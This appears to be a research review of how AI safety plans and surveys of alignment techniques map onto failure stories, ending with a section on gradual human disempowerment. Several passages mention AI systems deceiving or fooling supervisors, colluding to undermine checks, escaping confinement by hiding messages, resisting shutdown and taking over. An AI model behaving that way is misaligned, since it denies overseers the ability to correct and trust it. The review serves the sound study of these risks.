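The DeepMind plan also defers some risks that Shah and colleagues consider too speculative to plan for in detail. One is goal drift, in which a system's goals change while people are using it. A system that could learn and reason powerfully enough after training might revise its basic picture of the world, and goals that depended on the old picture might change too. Safety training would then offer little assurance about what the system would do. Shah and colleagues aim to address goal misgeneralisation, which originates in training, but they set goal drift aside because the reasoning abilities of models in early 2025 seemed much too weak to cause it. They recommend watching for signs that this is changing.

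Developers also put off addressing the new risks that superintelligence would bring, arguing that nobody yet knows what such a system could do. They expect that by then AI systems may have replaced human safety researchers, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. They call this bootstrapping, and it depends on alignment having worked at every earlier stage. Control might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it would not make the model do its best to align its successor.

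Developers can reasonably defer a danger only if they will have enough warning to prepare for it. The plan therefore assumes that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power, research effort and other inputs increase fairly gradually. Progress could still be fast. If AI systems took over much of the research, a great deal could change in a few months, and this would fit the assumption because research effort would have grown enormously too. Safety researchers would need similar help from AI to keep up. Shah and colleagues allow for some surprises, provided they are rare, moderate in size and limited to narrow skills. It is disputed whether progress will be this smooth.

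OpenAI relies on a similar view. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a single dramatic break, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore releases models step by step and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. If capabilities jumped, both companies' plans could fail for the same reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges, as a limitation, that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

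### Laws, norms and hopes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a wider range of dangers than the DeepMind plan covers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appear as a new country inside a data centre. He describes five worries a national security adviser would have about them. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies differ considerably between the five worries.

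| Group of risks | Techniques offered | Other defences offered |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: AI systems turn against people | Training on a constitution, interpretability, and monitoring (a form of control) | Public disclosure of problems; transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction, especially with biological weapons | Training models to refuse; classifiers that block dangerous answers | Transparency laws and perhaps stricter ones later; vaccines and other biological defences |
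| Misuse for seizing power | None | Bans on selling chips to China's government; AI for democracies' defence; legal limits on surveillance and propaganda; an international taboo; scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | None | Better data; choices by companies; philanthropy; progressive taxation |
| Indirect effects of rapid change | Further work on the constitution, for some harms | A hope that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate and prevent the rest |

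Fewer techniques appear after the second row because Amodei assumes, from the second group onwards, that AI systems already do what people want. This assumption is much the same as applying the single-system test. The remaining defences have to act on governments, companies and voters.

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The strongest measures against seizures of power are laws, such as export controls and perhaps a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses by the state. The taboo is a norm, as are the public promises Amodei suggests companies make, such as not to build up military hardware privately. None of these measures involves training a model, although Anthropic separately instructs its models not to assist with power grabs.

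Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, addresses the related danger of misuse by insiders. It recommends that a developer whose models can automate advanced research show that even malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff as well as by models. These measures might stop a rogue executive, but they are less likely to help if the company's leaders and its government are acting together.

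The economic section of Amodei's essay comes close to the story of gradual disempowerment. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for ordinary people and may stop working if AI removes this source of influence. The suggested responses include taxes, philanthropy and a healthier relationship between AI companies and government. Amodei describes the measures against job losses as ways to buy time, and hopes that AI will eventually help people restructure markets to work for everyone.

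One passage on indirect effects does connect a technique to a slow loss of human freedom. Amodei worries that people might be "puppeted" by AI systems that watch them constantly and tell them what to do and say. A better constitution might help by giving models real concern for their users' long-term interests. That could make an AI assistant less controlling, but it would not stop an employer from replacing its staff or a government from losing its reasons to listen to citizens. The essay does not explain how developers would train or test for such concern, so this is more a research direction than a defence.

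OpenAI divides its concerns into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Its definition of misuse is broader than DeepMind's because it includes any use of AI that violates laws and democratic values, such as censorship or surveillance. A ruler's repression can therefore count as misuse even if the developer approves of it. OpenAI's definition of misalignment covers actions with unintended negative consequences, which include some honest errors. Its safety training, testing and monitoring mainly address misuse and misalignment.

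Societal disruption includes growing inequality, changes in a society's dominant values, and authoritarian states pulling ahead of democratic ones. OpenAI says that some disruption may be unavoidable, that societies will need to decide democratically which trade-offs to accept, and that many solutions will require complex coordination. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI doesn't explicitly declare these problems out of scope, but it names no technique that would prevent them.

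### Rivals who do less

Every company's plan is vulnerable to careless competitors. Shah and colleagues warn that restraint by some developers may achieve little if another races ahead with no regard for safety. Their plan leaves out the governance needed to address this, though they consider it at least as important as the technical work. Amodei illustrates the pressure to drop safeguards with Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons, which account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some of its models. A company could save that money by removing them. Amodei thinks legislation is the only solution to the problem of irresponsible developers building AI systems that turn against people.

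This problem led Anthropic to rewrite its commitments. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic expects to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay its work as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

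GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concluded that being honest about these constraints was better than making commitments Anthropic would not keep. That seems right. The change also makes the gap easier to see, because the policy now states that one company's safety measures cannot keep the overall risk low.

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four developments: models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, misaligned models in positions of trust, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons and AI itself. None covers gradual disempowerment or the treatment of digital minds. Anthropic writes that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it focuses on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most.

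### An international research agenda

Companies might leave a danger out of their safety plans because they expect academics or governments to work on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) gives some idea of whether a broader group has different priorities. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes. The report covers only technical research and excludes research on AI policy.

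A summary for policymakers groups the priorities into seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, models with published weights, and loss of control. These priorities most clearly match the failure stories about misuse by outsiders and deceptive takeover. To address deceptive takeover, the contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to verify that AI systems used to supervise other AI are trustworthy.

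Several other stories get less direct attention. Better methods for specifying what a system should do would help with badly specified goals, and confining agents to controlled environments would limit the damage from honest errors. Testing groups of agents together could reveal harmful interactions among systems that are each aligned, although the consensus's companion report says safety practices for such groups are still being researched. For systems far beyond human ability, the agenda includes work on controlling highly capable AI. It also calls for hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their promises without revealing secrets, which could make it harder for a careless competitor to cheat.

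None of the seven areas covers gradual disempowerment, power seized with obedient AI, destructive conflict between AI systems, or mistreated digital minds. The area on AI agents in the economy deals with the reliability and security problems that are holding back adoption. Solving those problems would probably lead businesses to hand over more work to AI, which is how gradual disempowerment begins. The absence of these four stories from a summary is weaker evidence than DeepMind's written exclusions, though the decision to leave out policy research rules out many of the defences Amodei proposes.

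### Later versions

DeepMind's exclusions reflect its decisions as of April 2025. Shah and colleagues called their approach exploratory and expected it to change as evidence accumulated, so their reasons are likely to outlast the exact boundaries. Their argument about goal drift depends on the limits of models at the time, but their argument about structural risks would still apply to more capable models, because a better model would not give a developer the authority to create new institutions.

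Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0. The newest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 was 3.4, from July. That version still distinguishes the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry and keeps the statement that the policy is not comprehensive.

OpenAI's more recent publications mostly extend its work on misuse and misalignment. Its *Research and releases* lists a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports, and a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that describes stronger safeguards and expanded monitoring. It also lists an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls for international coordination, another political remedy.

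The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus divided research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition (Casper, Mindermann et al.) added a fourth, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes faster repair of software vulnerabilities, screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of serious incidents. These measures would help a society withstand attacks and malfunctions, but they assume that people still have the power to organise a response.

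## Matching stories to techniques

A company's safety plan shows what one organisation intends to work on. Finding the failure stories that no technique in the whole field claims to prevent requires comparing techniques with problems. Two published studies come close to this, though finding such stories was not the aim of either.

### Thirteen problems and about 70 research agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links to a year of published work into some 70 research agendas, which are loose clusters of work with similar methods, similar aims or the same leaders. For most agendas, the reviewers recorded which of 13 problems the work might help to solve. The problems come from David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), which explains how a proposal called Safeguarded AI would deal with each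 one. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives the number of agendas for each problem.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training do not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
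| Advanced systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation, whatever their final goals | 8 |
| A confined system might escape, for example by hiding messages or tricking people | 8 |
| Systems have reasons to resist shutdown and correction | 6 |
| The process that prevents an AI catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People cannot take part as equals when superintelligent systems bargain over values | 3 |
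| Humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may require plans too complex for people to check | 0 |

Many agendas have more than one tag, so the 128 tags in the table represent fewer than 128 agendas. The first three problems account for 79 of the tags.

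*Methodology* describes the tags as the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, which is different from a claim by the people doing the work. A tag could reflect a technique's stated purpose or a side benefit that its inventors never mentioned, and the counts treat both alike. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry, although they asked 50 safety researchers to quickly check the parts those researchers knew best.

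The counts do not measure effort either. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of four people work full time on giving AI systems humanlike ways of learning and more than 100 on attacking current models to expose their weaknesses, but each agenda adds one to the count for goals that fail in new situations.

Some important work has no tags and so adds nothing to any count. This includes the agendas on control and lie detectors, as well as tests of what models can do. The reason is clear for the tests, because the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), said that they helped with none of the problems and served as "a barometer". That would not explain the missing tags for control, since control protocols are supposed to prevent harm as well as measure it.

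The zero in the last row is probably not a real gap, because at least two agendas could reasonably have counted. Dalrymple's list includes an answer to the problem. People would check a formal description of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, instead of the plan itself. Both should be much simpler than the plan, and software would then prove that the plan meets the specification. Arb Research connects Safeguarded AI with an agenda called Guaranteed-Safe AI and names Dalrymple among the people working on it. The reviewers gave that agenda five tags but not this one. Debate, which is also meant to help people judge work they could not check alone, lacks the tag too.

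The row about someone else deploying first has the opposite weakness, because its three tags probably overstate the defence. One tag went to research on stopping attackers from planting hidden triggers in training data, and another to safeguards that are hard to remove from a model with published weights. These methods might stop somebody from corrupting a careful developer's model, but they would not stop a rival from building an unsafe model from scratch. The third went to AE Studio's search for methods that make models safer and more capable at the same time, which would remove a rival's reason for skipping them. Dalrymple proposed an effectively global limit on the computing power that anyone can use, enforced by monitoring, rather than an alignment technique.

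The AE Studio entry also gives reason to be careful with the data. A commenter from AE Studio reported that Arb Research had credited it with three papers whose titles did not exist, although the links led to real work. The review now has the correct titles. With only three agendas in the row, one careless entry can considerably change the conclusions drawn from it.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

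Dung and Mai, whose paper first appeared in October 2025, looked at techniques from the other direction. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might not provide safety, and asked which of seven techniques each condition would threaten:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of a safe system.
- Capability jump: capabilities become extreme, or advance suddenly.
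- Early deception: strong tendencies towards deceptive alignment appear early in a model's development.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine the techniques that rely on one system to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Hard judging: evaluating a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in alignment training but takes the wrong lesson from it into new situations.

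These are conditions rather than complete failure stories, though a few come close. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalisation | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
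| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Total "yes" | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 27 |

Of the 49 combinations, 27 are failures, 19 are not, and 3 are unclear. Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. For example, they reason that human feedback is safe from collusion because people supply all of it and no small group of raters has much influence. Debate fails at extreme capability levels because its judge is human. Some people compare the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human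 and a gorilla, and no format would let gorillas reliably judge a debate between humans. Dung and Mai rate the cost of debate as unclear because many rounds of argument and a human judge make it expensive, but AI stand-ins for the judge might lower the cost.

The table does not always match the text around it. It lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to early deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception would not threaten. The table also lists Scientist AI's vulnerability to capability jumps as unclear, whereas in the text Dung and Mai conclude that it is vulnerable, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could manipulate people or serve somebody who misuses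 it.

Following the text in these places would raise the number of failures from 27 to 30 and leave two cells unclear. Early deception and capability jumps would then each threaten five of the seven techniques. The table and the detailed discussion both treat representation engineering as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, but a later comparison with debate omits that weakness. These inconsistencies look like drafting slips, and none changes the overall pattern much.

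Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared weakness, threatening every technique except Scientist AI. It closely resembles the problem with the most agendas in the Shallow Review, which is that goals do not carry over to new situations. The two findings are compatible because Arb Research counted attempts to solve the problem, while Dung and Mai counted techniques that would be at risk if nobody solved it. The problem may have attracted 29 agendas because it is still far from solved.

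### How much several layers help

Shared weaknesses matter because developers plan to use several techniques at once. Dung and Mai explain why with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that safety depends on one technique that fails 1 percent of the time. The chance of a safety failure is then 1 in 100. Now suppose that a developer uses ten techniques instead, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, and a safety failure requires all ten to fail, the chance is

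0.1^10 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. Ten poor techniques are far safer than one good one. But if each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time. The last nine have added nothing, and the developer would have been ten times safer with the single good technique.

Real techniques probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small overlap does most of the damage. Suppose that each of the ten still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but that there is a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats them all. When that condition is absent, each fails independently about 9 percent of the time, or more exactly 1 time in 11. The chance that all ten fail is

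0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)^10 ≈ 0.01

which is about 1 in 100. A single rare weakness in common has made total failure 100 million times as likely as it would be with independent techniques. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

The cheapest techniques seem to have several weaknesses like this. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all fit easily into the way companies train models today, but according to the table, five of the seven conditions threaten all three. The more expensive techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have fewer weaknesses. Private companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For instance, if resistance to shutdown became a major problem, developers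 could switch to training agents that satisfy POST.

Dung and Mai are hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. Going by the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Representation engineering and Scientist AI would do even better, because they have no weakness in common. That pair could still fail, because two of the seven conditions can hold at once. If developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and their models also become deceptive early, neither technique would help. The techniques also have to be compatible. Scientist AI requires a new way of training models, and finding out whether it can work alongside the usual methods would take a good deal of research.

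An undefended failure story is the worst kind of shared weakness. Suppose a small group takes over a country using AI systems that faithfully follow its orders. A developer could have ten techniques for making AI systems do what their developers intend, all with completely independent technical failures, and none of them would hinder the group. The figure of one in ten billion applies only to disasters that all ten techniques were built to prevent.

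### Stories without a row

A table can show gaps only for the stories it includes, and both studies mostly cover problems with a single system. In the Shallow Review, eight of the 13 problems concern the behaviour or goals of one AI system, and those eight have 117 of the 128 tags. Of Dung and Mai's seven conditions, only the safety tax and collusion go beyond a single model and its training. Collusion covers systems that conspire against their overseers, but not systems that each do what their own developer intended and together cause a disaster.

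The two tables omit some failure stories, partly by design. Arb Research leaves out misuse, policy, resilience, indirect risk and AI rights. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, governance and the wider social setting to keep their analysis manageable, though they expect monitoring and governance to be useful as additional layers of protection. These choices are reasonable for a study of technical alignment, but they mean that searching the tables for empty rows would not reveal gradual disempowerment or the mistreatment of digital minds.

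If a story has no row in a table, the table doesn't show whether defences against it exist. Neither table has a row for misuse by outsiders, yet it is one of the stories that developers have done most to address. Work on groups of AI systems is also hard to identify. Arb Research lists two agendas on aligning multiple AI systems, one for theory and one for practical tools. The reviewers tagged both with three problems that a single system could cause: goals that fail in new situations, fooling human supervisors, and hacking software supervisors. They had no tag for harmful interactions between systems, so they recorded research on those interactions under other problems.

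The same thing happened to *Agentic Interpretability*, a paper by Been Kim and colleagues. Its subtitle describes it as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, but Arb Research tagged the agenda it belongs to with fooling supervisors and with goals that fail in new situations. A reader who relied on the tags rather than the titles would conclude that nobody had proposed a technique against gradual disempowerment.

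Other researchers use different categories. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, has separate categories for AI welfare and for political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups, so readers can ask how much work belongs in each.

Safety engineers have met this difficulty before. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) compares several of their methods, including failure mode and effects analysis. An analyst using this method considers how each component could fail, then traces the effects of each failure on the whole system. In the paper's AI example, the component is an alignment method such as human feedback, the failure is deceptive alignment, and the effect is an AI system that takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

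That approach suits Dung and Mai's question, but it is a poor way to find catastrophes in which every component works, because the analyst always starts from a failed component. Fault tree analysis starts from the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. A search for gaps should likewise begin with the stories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misaligned AI, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards, so there is no reason to expect one set of safeguards to cover every story.

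### The eleven stories and their nearest techniques

The next table matches each of the eleven failure stories with the technique that comes closest to addressing it. It also gives the grade of the claim and the source of the grade. A question mark means the grade is provisional because it comes from a title or a short summary.

| Failure story | Nearest technique | Grade of claim | Source of the grade | Status |
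|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive takeover | Scientist AI; agents that satisfy POST | Targeted | Papers by Bengio and colleagues and by Thornley | Not a gap |
| Pursuit of a badly specified goal | Human feedback; systems that settle for a good enough result | Targeted | Dung and Mai; Arb Research's summary | Not a gap |
| Catastrophic misuse by outsiders | Classifiers; safeguards that survive tampering | Targeted | Amodei's essay; Arb Research's summary | Not a gap |
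| Gradual disempowerment | Agentic interpretability | Targeted? | Subtitle of the paper by Kim and colleagues; Shah and colleagues declare the story out of scope | Candidate gap |
| Harm from groups of individually aligned systems | Tools for testing and auditing groups of AI systems | Partial? | Arb Research's summary | Candidate gap |
| Power seized or locked in with obedient AI | AI agents that obey the law | Partial or incidental? | Title in Arb Research's list | Candidate gap |
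| A capability jump or a change of goals in systems far beyond human ability | Methods for keeping goals stable while a system modifies itself | Partial, for changes of goals only? | Arb Research's summary; Shah and colleagues defer goal drift | Candidate gap |
| Severe honest error | Agents that ask for help when mistakes are irreversible | Partial? | Title in Arb Research's list; Shah and colleagues declare mistakes out of scope | Candidate gap |
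| Destructive conflict between AI systems | Verifiable commitments that leave no party worse off | Partial? | Title in Arb Research's list | Candidate gap |
| Mistreated digital minds | None found | None | Shah and colleagues and Arb Research both leave the subject out | Candidate gap |
| A competitor who uses no safety technique | Methods that make models safer and more capable at once | Partial? | Arb Research's tag and summary | Candidate gap |

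The last eight stories are only candidate gaps and need a closer look. Alignment techniques may well make targeted or partial claims to prevent several of them.

Gradual disempowerment is the most obvious example. Kim and colleagues even name it in their subtitle, but it is not yet clear which part of the story their technique is supposed to prevent. Helping people understand AI systems might keep people better informed without preserving their jobs or political influence.

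The table has no technique for preventing the mistreatment of digital minds. This is the clearest apparent gap, but it means very little because Arb Research chose not to cover AI rights in its review. Its list of safety teams at Anthropic even includes one for model welfare.

The row on systems far beyond human ability combines two dangers that may need different defences. Research on self-modifying systems addresses the danger that a system's goals will change, but it does not obviously help if capabilities jump and the goals were wrong from the beginning. Dung and Mai think that representation engineering would probably work on systems of any ability, which might help with a jump. But they are assessing someone else's technique, so their view does not count as a claim by its inventors.

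The careless competitor story is also hard to grade because a technique that makes models both safer and more capable would give a rival a selfish reason to adopt it. This counts as a partial claim if the inventors present the technique as a way to win over careless developers, but not if they present it simply as good engineering. Arb Research tagged AE Studio's agenda with this problem, but the tag is a reviewer's guess about what the work could achieve.

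## Gradual loss of human influence

The first candidate gap is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence without a sudden takeover. Most later work on it starts from the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so one that ruined the people it relies on would also ruin itself. The second reason may well matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

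In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. These figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customers earn wages too. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

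Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to other work. AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking, including in any new jobs that appear. Companies that insist on human oversight would then lose out to companies that don't. Employers and workers would also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar process in government, in which institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, and remove it.

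| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and most of the buying | Companies hire AI, and people have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas, including ones that harm people |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and AI runs offices and security forces |

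The scenario in the last row has a partial precedent in rentier states, which fund themselves with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can more easily ignore their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order, but automated forces could remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can backfire. Suppose automation eliminates most people's wages, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to protect them. Similarly, giving the government power over AI-made culture lets it influence what voters believe. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying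 and advertising.

Losing influence might look like prosperity. Suppose people's share of income falls from 60 percent to 6 percent while the economy grows twentyfold. Their total income doubles, but companies and governments have much more to gain from serving whoever controls the other 94 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy appears rich. This could end in extinction. In 2024, Andrew Critch, who wrote the "Production Web" story, put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover of control at 50 percent, which is his personal judgement.

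In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the story counts as a catastrophe only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI is not enough by itself, since people also depend on electricity and have not lost control of their governments as a result.

Suppose one developer builds an AI that schedules deliveries cheaply, another builds one that processes benefit claims, and a third builds one that writes popular films. People could lose their jobs and their influence even if each system did exactly what its developer intended. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent this.

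### Remedies and measurements

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". They suggested that governments could partly address the problem by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each one reduces what AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the more a company gains by getting around the limit. A country that adopted limits alone might also fall behind its rivals. These remedies are policies rather than alignment techniques, so they do not affect whether any alignment technique claims to prevent this failure.

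Kulveit and colleagues' proposal for AI delegates comes closer. A delegate would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with competitors too fast for the person to follow. The proposal directly addresses this story, but it does not explain how to build a delegate, so for now it is a research goal rather than a technique that can be graded.

They also want better measurements, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These measurements could warn people in time to act, but they wouldn't prevent the loss of influence by themselves. They are also hard to design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority. It adds that researchers still need a formal framework that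 defines the problem, even for military AI alone.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

disempowerment = value attainable without the adviser − value expected after relying on it

The measure judges both values by the person's original goals. If years of advice left someone less able to achieve those goals alone, the difference could be large. The paper leaves for future work the case where the adviser changes the goals themselves, which is part of what Amodei feared when he wrote of people being "puppeted" by AI. The paper does not claim to prevent the society-wide story.

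*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, published later in 2025 by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, lists possible projects, including studying how the British aristocracy lost power, developing indicators that governments could use, and simulating large groups of AI agents. The author considers red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". The most ambitious project is a theory of how a whole civilisation could stay aligned with its members. The author's best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned AI systems to work out this theory for them, which applies the bootstrapping hope from DeepMind's plan to a political problem.

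Another project would encourage developers to build AI that complements people, for example by creating benchmarks for how well a person and an AI work together. A commenter objected that full automation would soon follow anyway, so a brief boost to human work would achieve little. The author replied that the period when a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable, and that developers pursue fully autonomous agents partly because they are an easy target to aim for. The commenter still doubted that the effect would be more than marginal. The projects target this failure story, but most are questions to study and none is a finished technique.

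### Techniques that try to preserve human power

Some researchers have gone further and designed AI systems to increase what people can do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes Empower, a method that trains an assistant to write only the text that another model can predict well enough. In programming, the assistant fills in the routine code and leaves the important design decisions to the user. The paper presents this as a way to be helpful without guessing the user's goal. Its help against gradual disempowerment is incidental, since it would keep programmers involved only as long as their employers wanted them.

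In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) cite the argument that AI can gradually disempower people, and they call human disempowerment their main worry. They propose giving an AI the objective of maintaining people's power and spreading it fairly. The AI would estimate how many different goals each person could achieve if they wanted to, so it would not have to know what anyone actually wants.

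If someone can certainly and immediately achieve any one of k goals, their power is log₂ k. Having 2 such options gives 1 unit of power, 4 options give 2 units, and 16 options give 4. For a group, the AI combines each person's power I as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone in the group, and a larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Take ξ = 1 for illustration, and suppose that Ann has 16 options and Ben has 2. The group's score is then

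P = −log₂(1/16 + 1/2) ≈ 0.83

Raising Ann's options from 16 to 256 increases the score only to 0.99, while raising Ben's from 2 to 4 increases it to 1.68. An AI with this objective therefore has little reason to make powerful people more powerful and a strong reason to help those with few options. It also looks ahead, so it should avoid actions that would permanently reduce what people can do. Heitzig and Potham argue that such an AI would tend to follow orders, accept correction and share resources fairly.

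This claim is partial because it depends on the AI having a good model of the world and of how people behave, and because the mathematics covers one AI system dealing with several people, while the story involves many competing systems. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper. Somebody also has to choose this objective. A company that wants to cut its wage bill would be buying an AI that treats its employees' loss of options as a harm, and a rival could buy one that doesn't.

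The agentic interpretability paper by Kim and colleagues also claims, at most, to help prevent a gradual loss of human influence, because understanding AI systems would not by itself preserve anyone's job or political influence.

Gradual disempowerment is not a complete gap by the definition used here, because Heitzig and Potham claim to address a version of it. But in this story people lose influence mainly because companies and governments choose to replace them with cheaper and faster AI, and none of these techniques is claimed to prevent that. The statement that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan still seems correct.

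### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for signs that AI was already disempowering individuals. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell all this from transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a delusion, tell a user that their partner is a bad person, or script every message in a relationship. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more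 capable one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

| What Sharma and colleagues looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
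| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

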